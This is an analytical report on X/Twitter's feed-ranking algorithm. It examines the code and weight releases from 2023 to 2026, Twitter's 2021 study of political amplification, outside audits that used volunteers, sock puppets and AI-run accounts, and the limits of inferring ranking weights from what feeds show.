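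Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that select and order what users see belong to the two least inspectable grades. This is true of the models, but their inventory puts the weights and switches in grade II. X could disclose those much more easily, because it would only have to publish a list of numbers.

### Code that no longer runs

The check in step 3 mattered because the 2025 update rebuilt the For You feed but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Their files read 36 parameters that the 2025 code doesn't define. The July 2023 version defines all 36, and the 2025 feed no longer uses the code that reads them, so the missing definitions aren't evidence that X is hiding settings.

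The leftovers in the 2025 code include the filters against posts that link to competitors and the 17 weights of the 2023 ranking model. Someone who found the competitor filter there could have reported in good faith that X was still using it, but the release doesn't support that conclusion.

The explicit boosts for subscribers are also gone, or remain only in code that doesn't run. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts and let those posts reach non-followers without the usual requirement that someone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author. The July 2023 version added multipliers of 1.1 and 1.3 for creators who were eligible to sell subscriptions.

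Paying may still help authors. The 2025 code passes the author's paid verification status to the ranking model, which could have learned to predict either more or less engagement for subscribers. X's push notifications also still come from a 2023 service that puts verified authors first by default. To find out whether subscribers gain, an auditor would need to run the model on matched pairs of posts that differ only in verification status.

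The audit also found that the Grok component, when switched on, labels each post's political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as being for metrics only, as with the party labels that readers found in 2023. The released code is consistent with that, since no filter, multiplier or model input uses the label. The code can also log how many posts of each kind a viewer received, but this logging is off by default. It is unknown what X's unreleased services do with the label.

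Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that, because they read the code without watching it run, they can't say which parts X uses, how often, or with what effect on the feed.

### The January and May 2026 releases

X opened its second repository on 20 January 2026. It contained a new system in which Phoenix, now adapted from Grok-1, predicts 15 kinds of action. PPC Land noted that the code came without its version history, the weights, the trained model, the training data or tests. The code that recommends advertisements, which Musk had promised to include, was also missing. In its notes on Phoenix, X (2026) described the contents as "example code".

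X said it had left the weights out of its code release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said the release gave a "pretense" of transparency because nobody could use it for an audit. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever the other code does. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model.

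Both the 2023 system and the new one score posts using predictions. The 2023 formula multiplied its weights by predicted probabilities, so Lazzaroni was wrong when he told Engadget that it counted real likes and shares. But he and Thickstun had a good case that the new system is harder to inspect. X says it has removed every hand-written feature and most simple rules, so ranking depends more on the neural network.

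The 15 May release added some of the missing pieces. xAI lists a small trained version of Phoenix, a script that runs retrieval and ranking together, code for placing advertisements in the feed, and a service called Grox that classifies posts, for instance as spam. Researchers could now run a miniature of the system without training it first, but they still couldn't reproduce X's ranking because the small model wasn't the live one. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, which appears to describe this release, the weights were also still missing.

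### The August 2026 release

On 13 August 2026, X published a release that made the released codebase 10 to 15 times bigger. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* excerpts a TechCrunch interview with Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product. He said the release included the core code that gathers and ranks posts, as well as systems that filter out posts that may break the rules. People could run some parts, such as the ranker, outside the company. Coleman expected people to be "fairly shocked" that X was releasing this.

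The release included the weights. The table takes two of them from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, and the rest from *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Share (general) | 2 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post, if author and viewer follow each other | 20 |
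| Quote | 5 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Expanding a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some readers divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct this, since the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to reactions a post has already received. X also wrote that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The average post therefore loses less than half as much from the report term as it gains from likes (234 ÷ 1,000 = 0.234, against 0.5).

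Readers of the same code also disagreed on other points. Antipov reports that X drops posts older than 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the age limit varies by post source, so a single 48-hour rule is too broad. On mass reporting, Antipov cites X's explanation that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the user saw the post in the home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, because coordinated reports could still affect moderation or model training.

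The code also contains features that X has built but turned off by default. One is an alternative scoring method that compares each post with the average of its batch. Another would multiply the scores of posts from outside a brand-new user's network by 0.00001, which would almost remove them from the feed. A reader who found the second feature but didn't notice that it was off by default might well report that X hides these posts from new users.

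### What X still keeps closed

X did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Its stated reason, which Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, is that spammers and other bad actors could use them to evade moderation. In his Knight First Amendment Institute piece on the 2023 release, Narayanan accepted this kind of risk but didn't think it counted against transparency in principle, since platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. Outsiders can't judge whether X's caution is justified in this case without seeing what it withheld.

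An anonymous guide to the August code, *What's missing*, lists further omissions, including the live Phoenix model's learned parameters, the auction that selects advertisements, the method for building a user's history of actions, and several severity cutoffs that X replaced with 9.99. The guide is a weak source, but its list is plausible and fits what Coleman and others described. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, similarly notes that the training data and final model are missing, and calls it unsurprising that X keeps such sensitive material private.

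The August release fully addressed the January complaint about weights, but only part of the complaint about models. X published the code that trains and runs Phoenix, with synthetic data to try it on. A researcher can now build a model of the same design, but its predictions will differ from X's because it will be trained on different data.

### How quickly the August weights changed

The weights in the table are already out of date. An X user who reads each new release with an AI model's help, Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, has tracked the weight for "not interested":

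| Date (2026) | "Not interested" |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| Around the start of December | −55.72 |

A change in one weight means little until we know how the others changed, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged. Mick describes the penalty for "not interested" as larger than before, and the raw number did grow by 29%. But the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86.4 likes to 78.7. Relative to copying a link, whose weight stayed at 20, the penalty rose from 2.2 copies to 2.8.

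Mick isn't an official source, so these figures should be checked against the repository. If they are right, X has been updating the public code far more often than it did between 2023 and 2025. Researchers would then be able to match an outside study to the weights from the same month, which nobody could do for the audits of Twitter in 2020.

### Does the published code match the running system?

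In July 2026 Musk promised outside verification that X's running system matches its published code, but that promise appears to be unfulfilled. X has since said that it gave outside researchers early access to the August code and that they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer on their own, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This shows that the code works, but not that X's servers run the same code with the same settings, and none of the reports on the release describes a test of that.

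Checking whether the published code matches what X actually runs would require access to X's logs. For example, an auditor could pick 1,000 feed requests at random, run them through the published code with the live models and settings, and compare the results with what those users received. Some mismatches would be expected, because X runs experiments that give different groups of users different settings. But if Musk's posts consistently appeared higher than the code ranked them, that would suggest X was boosting them in a way the published code doesn't show.

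X's new "Under the Hood" page is a partial substitute. It lets some users download a summary of labels that X applied to their account and posts over the past month and that may have limited their reach. The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in that month. Users can compare their labels with the published filtering rules, but they have to trust that X reported both accurately. The labels don't show how the ranker scored a post.

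European law may offer another way to get information about these systems. Bekavac and Mayer explain that the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand an explanation of how a very large platform's recommender system works, and gives approved researchers access to non-public data. The law doesn't mention source code, but it doesn't exclude it either. Bekavac and Mayer's 13 dead ends could serve as a list of things to request.

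### Checks to make before relying on a disclosure

A disclosure can concern the right period and the right part of the system and still be poor evidence. Before treating it as decisive, a reader should check:

1. Does it record a decision or only a proposal? A launch note, or a later document that treats the change as made, is worth much more than a plan.
2. Are the numbers live? They could be defaults or settings for one experiment. Values like 0.0 and 9.99 are probably placeholders.
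3. Does the running system reach this code, and is the feature on?
4. Did the company change the number later, and what happened to the other weights?
5. Could a missing part reverse the conclusion? The removal of the subscriber multipliers doesn't show that subscribers lost their advantage if the model can still see who pays.
6. Who chose the material, and would evidence on the other side have come out too?

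The claim that X's formula rewards posts likely to draw replies holds up fairly well for August 2026, when a reply had ten times the weight of a like, provided the published weights were live, as X says. By December, whether the claim holds depends on the post. X had begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to X's description of the label, predicted replies don't count towards such a post's score. Mick found most of the code for this in place. The final switch is not in the public repository, but Mick thinks it is probably on.

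## Do platforms' internal experiments agree with outside measurements of amplification?

Internal experiments and most outside audits both measure exposure, so they should be easier to compare with each other than an audit is with a code release. The main difficulty is that researchers have used "amplification" for several different quantities.

The best-documented experiment is Twitter's, which the company published in October 2021 as *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Ferenc Huszár and five colleagues wrote the study; one was a paid consultant to Twitter and the others were staff. Facebook's main counterpart is a set of experiments it ran with academics during the 2020 US election.

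### How Twitter measured amplification

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the old timeline, which showed posts and retweets from followed accounts, newest first. New accounts could also be randomly assigned to this holdback group when they joined. The comparison group was a random 4% of accounts with the ranked timeline.

Twitter reported 186 million daily users in the second quarter of 2020, so the 1% holdback group had about 1.9 million daily users and the 4% comparison group had about 7.4 million. Later papers often describe the experiment as covering about two million users, but that figure counts only the holdback group's daily users.

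Huszár and colleagues measured reach. They counted a user as reached if at least half of a post stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day and country, they then compared how many people in each group had seen at least one post from a given set, such as all the posts by one party's legislators:

amplification = ((comparison users reached + 1) ÷ (4 × holdback users reached + 4) − 1) × 100%

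The formula includes a 4 because the comparison group was four times as large. The added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero and barely change the result for large audiences.

Suppose 1,000 holdback users and 6,000 comparison users in Spain see a post from a party on a given day. The party's amplification is (6,001 ÷ 4,004 − 1) × 100%, or just under 50%. Amplification of 0% means that both groups were equally likely to see the party's posts, and 100% means that users with the ranked timeline were twice as likely to see them as holdback users.

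The team applied this to posts from 1 April to 15 August 2020 by members of the national legislatures of the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They found 3,634 accounts. Some legislators had more than one account, so the number of legislators is lower, though the figure is sometimes reported as 3,634 legislators. The team included replies and quote posts but excluded plain retweets, because several legislators might retweet the same post.

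### Parties, politicians and news

In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right got more amplification than its counterpart on the left. In the seventh, Germany, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). Leaving out senior members of the government and opposition in those two countries didn't change the pattern. Ranking also didn't consistently favour whoever was in power.

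Every party's amplification figure was positive, but this doesn't show that Twitter favoured politicians. The ranked timeline could include posts that a user's friends had liked, which the old timeline never did, and people may have read more of a feed they found more interesting. Either would raise the reach of many kinds of post, so the differences between parties are more informative.

Those differences disappeared when the team looked at politicians one at a time. Ranking increased the reach of some by up to 400% and reduced the reach of others, and the team found no statistically significant link between a politician's amplification and party. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party share some of their audience. In the invented example below, the two groups of users are the same size, and each party has two politicians:

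| | People reached, chronological | People reached, ranked | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four politicians | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Party A | 100 (the same people see both) | 400 (no one sees both) | 300% |
| Party B | 200 (no one sees both) | 300 (100 people see both) | 50% |

Party A gets six times the amplification of Party B even though no politician does better than any other. So "Twitter's ranking favoured the right" fairly summarises the parties' combined reach, but not what happened to a typical right-wing politician. The lack of a statistically significant link also doesn't prove there was none, because individual results varied so much that a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

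For news, the team looked at posts by any user that linked to articles from outlets with a sizeable US audience. They sorted the outlets by political bias using two commercial ratings, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The AllSides set had about 6.26 million articles in 100.6 million posts, and the Ad Fontes set had 5.1 million articles in 88.8 million posts.

With the AllSides ratings, partisan outlets got more amplification than centrist ones, and the partisan right got marginally more than the partisan left's 12%. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left's figure was distinctly low, at 10.5%, and the other categories differed little, except that neutral outlets again got less. The two companies agree fairly well about right-wing outlets, but Ad Fontes tends to place left-wing ones nearer the centre. Fox News and the New York Post were amplified more than other outlets in their categories,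 while Breitbart, BuzzFeed News and the LA Times were amplified less.

These figures are far smaller than the parties', perhaps partly because the measure counts a person only once a day, however many links he or she sees. If 60% of holdback users see at least one link from a category, its amplification can't exceed 67%, even if everyone in the comparison group sees one. The limit is much higher for a party with a small audience.

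### What the experiment can say about cause

When Twitter announced the results, it wrote that the study identified "what" was happening, and that finding out why was much harder because people's behaviour and the system's design both contribute. Twitter considered amplification a problem if the system's construction gives one side preferential treatment, and said more work on root causes was needed to tell whether that was happening.

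A holdback group compares the whole ranked timeline with the whole chronological one, so it can't show whether the effect came from the weights, the trained models, the recommended posts, or right-wing parties writing posts that more people wanted to answer. Huszár and colleagues mention differences in party strategy as a possible explanation but didn't test it. The formula Twitter published in 2023 can't settle the question either, for the same reasons that apply to the other audits of Twitter from 2020.

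The size of the effect is also uncertain. Holdback users saw retweets from people they followed who had the ranked timeline, so ranking partly affected the holdback group too. The team also counted users in the comparison group as having the ranked timeline even if they switched to newest-first. Both probably made the measured differences smaller than the true ones. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve its ranking over the years, so the figures describe the system of mid-2020 rather than one fixed algorithm.

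The study does allow one proper check of an earlier claim. Conservatives had long complained that Twitter suppressed them, but an Economist article of 1 August 2020, which Huszár and colleagues cite, had the headline "Twitter's algorithm does not seem to silence conservatives". The article appeared more than a year before the disclosure and concerned the same summer as the study. The study's results supported the headline, and contradicted the complaint, for mainstream right-wing parties on the ranked timeline.

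But the complaint about suppression was often about moderation, which this experiment cannot test for bias. Twitter applied its rules on removing or hiding posts to both timelines in the same way. If moderators had deleted a thousand conservative posts, those posts would have vanished from both groups and left the ratio more or less unchanged.

Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper before publication, which is a reason for some caution. The authors said that none of these teams asked for changes and that they knew of no case in which Twitter had refused to publish a paper. They had originally planned to study abuse and misinformation as well, but chose politics because better outside data existed for it. None of this suggests that the political results are wrong. Other researchers could request aggregated data and repeat the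 main calculations, but they couldn't check the raw counts.

### Four outside measurements

Outsiders have since measured amplification in several ways.

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, 2023) collected the feeds of volunteers in a French data-donation audit. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Nature, 2026) paid American users to stay on one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks, then asked about their opinions. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, 2024) ran sock-puppet accounts during the 2024 US presidential election. Morosini and colleagues used accounts run by AI agents in November 2024.

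| Study | Period | Sample | Baseline | Main political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and colleagues | March to early April 2023 | 463 volunteers on desktop computers | Everything the accounts they followed had published | Left-leaning users saw more of like-minded friends; centre-right users saw more of friends further to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues | July to September 2023 | 4,965 US users, of whom several hundred recorded both feeds | The same user's chronological feed | Conservative posts 19.9% more common, liberal posts 3.1% |
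| Ye and colleagues | 2 October to 19 November 2024 | 120 sock puppets in four groups of 30 | Accounts that followed a politically balanced mix | Partisan accounts saw more of their own side; accounts following nobody saw more from the right |
| Morosini and colleagues | 5 to 28 November 2024 | 1,120 AI-run accounts with 14 personas | The same account's chronological feed | More right-leaning content; no significant change in left-leaning content |

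All four came out after Twitter's paper, so none of them predicted its result, and they cover a later period. They still help show how much a result depends on how researchers define amplification.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The two studies from November 2024 seem to disagree. Ye and colleagues found that accounts set up as left-leaning saw less right-leaning content, and the largest drops in exposure included posts by Elon Musk and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Morosini and colleagues found that the ranked feed showed more right-leaning content even to left-leaning accounts.

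Both can be right, because they used different baselines. Suppose right-leaning posts make up these shares of three feeds:

- 2% of a left-leaning account's chronological feed
- 6% of the same account's ranked feed
- 20% of a balanced account's ranked feed

Ranking has tripled the share (+200%) compared with the account's own chronological feed, which shows what happens when someone switches from one feed to the other. The left-leaning account sees 70% less than the balanced account, which shows how strongly X adapts the ranked feed to the people a user follows.

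Ye and colleagues had a good reason for their choice, because they studied only recommended posts from accounts the puppets didn't follow, and a chronological feed contains almost none of those. Their percentages still can't be compared directly with Twitter's. Their formula gives more weight to posts near the top of the feed. It also adds 1 to the number of times an author appears per thousand posts, so an author who goes from 1 to 2 appearances gets an amplification of 50% instead of 100%.

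There was no baseline for their accounts that followed nobody. Among the 20 authors these accounts saw most, right-leaning authors had 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning authors had 12.9%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31.4% and 20.8%. These figures are useful as a measure of what a new user was likely to see in the weeks around the election. But if right-leaning authors were posting more or getting more replies, a simple list of the most popular posts could have had the same tilt.

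Bouchaud and colleagues compared each political group's share of the posts on a person's screen with its share of all posts published by the accounts that person followed. For 92 left and centre-left users, like-minded accounts had a 21% larger share on screen than among the published posts, and right-leaning accounts had a 31% smaller share. For 33 centre-right users, accounts further to the right had an 88% larger share on screen, though this figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 31% to 168%. There were too few far-right volunteers to analyse.

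This baseline includes only accounts the user chose to follow, so it shows whether the feed reflects the user's own choices but doesn't measure the average reach of left and right. The team looked at recommended posts separately and found that far-right posts were 1.9 to 4.2 times as common there as among posts from followed accounts. The ratio was highest for far-left users, as one would expect even from neutral recommendations, because someone who follows almost no far-right accounts will see more far-right posts in nearly any sample of other people's posts.

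### Reach and share of the feed

Even with the same baseline, researchers can count people or posts. Twitter counted people, while the four outside studies counted how often posts appeared, either as a share of the feed or relative to what people had published.

A reader might see five of a newspaper's posts a day in the chronological feed but only one in the ranked feed. Ranking would then cut the newspaper's exposure by 80%, measured in posts seen. Twitter's method would show no change, because it counts the reader as reached in both cases. If the ranked feed also showed one post to someone who would otherwise have seen none, the newspaper's reach would double by Twitter's method, even though its views would fall from five to two.

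This may explain two findings from 2020 that seem to conflict. The sock-puppet audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos found far fewer posts with outside links in the ranked timeline. Twitter's study, which covered those weeks and others, found that most categories of news links reached more people under ranking. Ranking could well have shown each person fewer links while showing links to more people.

The 2023 result for news is also hard to compare with Twitter's. Gauthier and colleagues found 58% fewer posts from news organisations in the ranked feed. They counted posts from the outlets' own accounts, while Twitter had counted links posted by anyone, because the outlets' accounts produced only a small fraction of the views. The ranked feed could therefore show fewer of an outlet's own posts while still showing links to its articles posted by readers. X may also have changed how it treated news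 by 2023, and we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference is due to that.

### Follow lists and new accounts

A platform's algorithm can influence even a chronological feed, because people may have discovered some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues measured this effect. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks became more likely to follow conservative political activists. The share of conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of users who had never switched. The exact size of this difference is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points and only a small part of the sample recorded their feeds.

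The finding matters for studies that compare one person's two feeds, because they hold the follow list fixed and so miss any effect ranking has already had on that list. Members of Twitter's holdback group had never had a ranked timeline, so a difference in reach could include up to four years of differences in whom people chose to follow, although the holdback group did get suggestions of accounts to follow, as everyone did. All else being equal, Twitter's method should find larger effects than a comparison of one person's two feeds.

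Accounts created by researchers have the opposite problem: they have hardly any history. Ye and colleagues' accounts followed only media outlets, politicians and parties, and never liked or clicked on anything. That keeps the experiment controlled, but real people also follow friends and football clubs, and X has a record of what they have read. Morosini and colleagues used more active AI agents, which they prompted to like a post, follow its author or read the replies at least once every five posts.

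These AI-run accounts were still new, and they chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts. If those suggestions leaned one way, the chronological baseline would too, and the study would understate the total effect of X's recommendations. The study's strength is that each persona had a fixed political outlook before it opened the app. In studies of real users, researchers often have to infer people's politics from behaviour that the feed has already influenced.

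### Right-leaning content before and after the sale

Several outside studies found a political tilt to the right, as Twitter's did. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18 automated accounts during the US midterm elections in autumn 2022, around the time Musk took over. It found a small shift to the right in the ranked feed for every group of accounts, although the people an account followed made much more difference. Efstratiou and colleagues found greater reach for right-leaning accounts in February 2023, and the studies from summer 2023 and November 2024 found more right-leaning posts.

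This evidence makes a persistent tilt more plausible, but a measurement from 2024 can't confirm the 2020 result because the system had changed. By 2024, Twitter had a new owner, had rebuilt parts of its ranking and had probably lost some users and gained others. The tilt could have disappeared in 2021 and come back for another reason.

Efstratiou and colleagues provide some evidence that the reasons did change. They reanalysed the feeds that Milli and co-authors had collected to see which accounts gained most from ranking. Accounts gained more if Musk had replied to or retweeted them, or if they posted agitating content. Once the team controlled for Musk's attention, verification and posting style, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. In a politically balanced set of 376 people, Musk's own posts appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 and the chronological feeds of 94.

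The disappearance of the right-leaning advantage under these controls is easy to overinterpret. If right-leaning accounts gain because they post angrier material, the system may be rewarding anger regardless of party. But if Musk mostly replies to one side, his attention may be how that side gets its advantage, so controlling for it removes part of what a critic would want to count. His influence as owner also can't explain the tilt that Twitter measured in 2020, before he owned it.

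(The same analysis has a result that bears on the multiplier for subscribers in Twitter's released code. Accounts with paid verification gained no more visibility from ranking than unverified ones, even though the code published a month later contained that multiplier. As an observational comparison, it can't say what would have happened to the same accounts without the boost.)

Average amplification figures also obscure large differences between groups of users. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw, an increase of 72%. For Republicans and independents, they rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, an increase of 3%. Two audits of the same feed could therefore report very different amplification just because one had recruited more Democrats.

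### Political extremes and toxic posts

Twitter's study found that far-left and far-right parties, such as Vox in Spain, Alternative for Germany and La France Insoumise, generally got less amplification than mainstream parties in the same country. It found no support for the popular belief that Twitter's ranking favours the political extremes.

Outside studies have found more partisan and hostile content in the ranked feed. Milli and co-authors had readers rate each post from far left to far right, and posts in the ranked feed were 0.24 standard deviations further from the centre. Morosini and colleagues found more posts that set social groups against each other. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from political activists were 27% more common.

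These results don't contradict Twitter's, because a legislator's party is a poor guide to how extreme a post is. Members of mainstream and far-right parties alike can write vicious posts or posts about local issues. Most partisan posts don't come from legislators anyway. Huszár and colleagues also noted that Twitter's ranking seemed to amplify partisan news outlets more than neutral ones. Their result contradicts the claim that the ranking gave extra reach to extreme *parties* in 2020, but whether it did so for extreme content that year is still an open question.

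The findings conflict more directly on toxic posts. Bouchaud and colleagues found that insults, threats and obscenities were 49% more common in their volunteers' feeds in early 2023 than among all posts by the volunteers' friends. According to Duskin and colleagues, Bandy and Lazovich's randomised comparison of Twitter's two timelines found a lower rate of mildly abusive content in the ranked timeline, although users with that timeline saw more of it in total.

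The rate of abusive posts can fall while the total rises if people read more. Someone who reads 100 posts, 2% of them abusive, sees two abusive posts, while someone who reads 200, 1.5% of them abusive, sees three. But this doesn't reconcile the two studies, because Bouchaud and colleagues also measured a rate, and theirs rose. The studies differed in their participants, baseline and definition of abuse, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The internal experiment therefore supports the claim that ranking makes Twitter more toxic if toxicity is measured by the number of abusive posts people see, but contradicts it if toxicity is measured by the share of posts that are abusive.

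### Facebook's 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, and they published the results in 2023. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the chronological feed reduced people's use of the platforms and substantially changed the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

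The experiment also measured how ranking changed Facebook's feed. Duskin and colleagues report that the ranked feed had more content from like-minded sources and less from untrustworthy ones than the chronological feed. The second result was favorable to Facebook, whose staff had warned for years that engagement-based ranking spread misinformation.

Bagchi and colleagues challenged the experiment's finding in 2024. They argued that the ranked feed may have contained less untrustworthy content because of an emergency measure Facebook introduced around the election. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a temporarily altered version of the ranked one.

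An invented example shows how much this could matter. Say untrustworthy sources normally make up 4% of the ranked feed and 3% of the chronological feed. An emergency measure that lowers their scores cuts the ranked figure to 2%. The chronological feed doesn't use scores, so it stays at 3%. An experiment run that month will correctly find that ranking reduces untrustworthy content, though in an ordinary month ranking increases it. (A measure that deleted posts outright would affect both feeds and distort the comparison less.)

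The researchers assigned feeds at random and compared the two groups over the same weeks, which supports the result as a description of Facebook in late 2020. It doesn't show what the ranked feed does the rest of the time, which is how many readers would understand a finding about "Facebook's algorithm". To learn that, the researchers would need a dated list of ranking changes and, ideally, a repeat of the experiment after Facebook had lifted the emergency measures.

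An outside measurement gives the criticism some support. Bandy and Diakopoulos studied visits to news sites using web browsing records from the same election. According to a summary by Duskin and colleagues, Facebook increased the reach of low-quality publishers overall, but changes to its ranking reduced visits to them. This fits the idea that an emergency change could have reversed the usual pattern. However, website visits are only an indirect measure of what appears in a feed, and the study had no randomly assigned chronological group for comparison.

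The finding on attitudes raises a separate problem, because the Facebook experiment took the ranked feed away from people who had already been using it, perhaps for years. Gauthier and colleagues did the same with some X users in 2023 and also found no significant effect on political views. But when they switched other users from the chronological feed to the ranked one, those users put 0.11 standard deviations more emphasis on issues that Republicans prioritise, and their attitudes to the war in Ukraine shifted 0.12 standard deviations towards Russia's position. Their party identification didn't change.

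A likely explanation is that people keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed after they leave it. If the same is true of Facebook, turning ranking off for a few months would reveal little about how it had already affected people's opinions. However, only 24% of participants in the X experiment had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they had chosen it, so they may respond differently to political posts than other users do. People also use Meta's platforms for different purposes than X. Moving long-standing chronological users onto Facebook's ranked feed would test the explanation directly, but it would be hard to find many such users on a service that ranks by default.

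## Can outsiders work out which kinds of engagement a ranking formula rewards?

Audits can measure how much exposure a ranked feed gives to angry posts or to one political side. It is much harder to show that this exposure results from a large weight on replies in the ranking formula. A study of X in August 2026 proposed an explanation of this kind, and the next day a former X executive appeared to confirm it.

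### What one pair of posts reveals

Suppose an auditor knows that a formula counts only likes and replies, and somehow also knows the predictions for two posts:

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.2% |
| Post B | 2% | 0.8% |

The feed puts B above A. If L is the weight of a like and R the weight of a reply, this means that

0.02L + 0.008R > 0.10L + 0.002R

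This simplifies to 0.006R > 0.08L, so the formula must weight a reply more than about 13.3 times as heavily as a like. The auditor has learned only a lower limit, so the true ratio could be 14 or 14,000.

A lower limit on how many likes a reply is worth is enough to rule out some formulas. Both of Twitter's 2023 formulas, in which a reply was worth 54 and then 27 likes, put B first. The weights X published in August 2026, in which a reply is usually worth 10 likes, put A first, so seeing B ranked first would rule them out. A second pair of posts can supply an upper limit. If a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply ranks above one with a 1% chance of a like and a 0.3% chance of a reply, a reply must be worth less than 20 likes.

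With enough pairs the range becomes very narrow. Pan Li and Shuang Gao prove in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the order of all possible combinations of predictions would fix the weights completely, apart from their scale. But a real auditor sees only the combinations that turn up in feeds, and has to guess the predictions. Small changes to the example have a large effect on the answer:

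| Change to the example | What B's higher rank implies |
|---|---|
| None | A reply weighs more than 13.3 likes |
| The model gave A a 5% chance of a like, not 10% | More than 5 likes |
| A comes from an account the user doesn't follow, so its score is multiplied by 0.75 | More than 8.5 likes |
| A also has a 0.1% chance of negative feedback, at Twitter's 2023 weight of −148 likes | Nothing about replies |

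In the last case, post B would rank first even if the formula ignored replies. X's 2025 code had 30 ranking weights, so each pair of posts gives the auditor one inequality with up to 30 unknowns.

### Why more data may not help

Predictions for different kinds of engagement tend to rise and fall together, because an interesting post draws more of every kind. If every post's chance of a reply were exactly a tenth of its chance of a like, all positive weights would produce the same order, and comparing more pairs of posts would reveal nothing further about the weights. Posts that draw many replies and few likes are more informative, but they are often unusual in other ways. For example, they may be hostile, and hostile posts may also hold people's attention for longer, which the formula could reward separately.

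Auditors also rarely see the posts the system considered and left out. Suppose arguments make up 10% of what a user's friends post, but the software that gathers candidate posts favours accounts the user has argued with. Arguments might then make up half of the candidates, and a formula that ordered those candidates at random would still fill half the feed with arguments. An auditor could easily mistake this for a large weight on replies.

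The trained models also make it harder to work out which engagement the formula rewards, because they learn a user's habits whatever the weights are. Someone who argues with political opponents probably also spends time reading their posts. At X's August 2026 weight of 0.004 per second, ten extra seconds of expected reading add 0.04 to a post's score, as much as an extra 0.8 percentage points of reply probability would add at a reply weight of 5. Opponents' posts could therefore rise in this user's feed even if X set the reply weight to zero.

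An experiment can remove some of this uncertainty. If two sock-puppet accounts read the same posts for the same length of time and only one replies, comparing their feeds could show whether replies change the feed. But the size of the effect depends on the weight on replies multiplied by the rise in the predicted probability of a reply. A post's score could rise by 0.06 because the weight is 6 and the probability rose by 1 percentage point, or because the weight is 30 and the probability rose by 0.2 points.

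### The 2026 study of users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X's ranked feed favours posts that express the values its users say they hold. They did not try to estimate weights. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active US users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their For You and Following feeds.

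The study used 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition, dominance and pleasure. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, where some support each other and others, such as achievement and caring, conflict. A questionnaire measured how participants ranked these values, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

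The team then took posts from accounts that participants followed and estimated how each value affected a post's chances of promotion into the For You feed. This partly solves the problem that outsiders can't see the posts X considered but didn't show, since the Following feed shows posts that X could have promoted. The method leaves out recommended posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, which made up about half of the average timeline in 2023.

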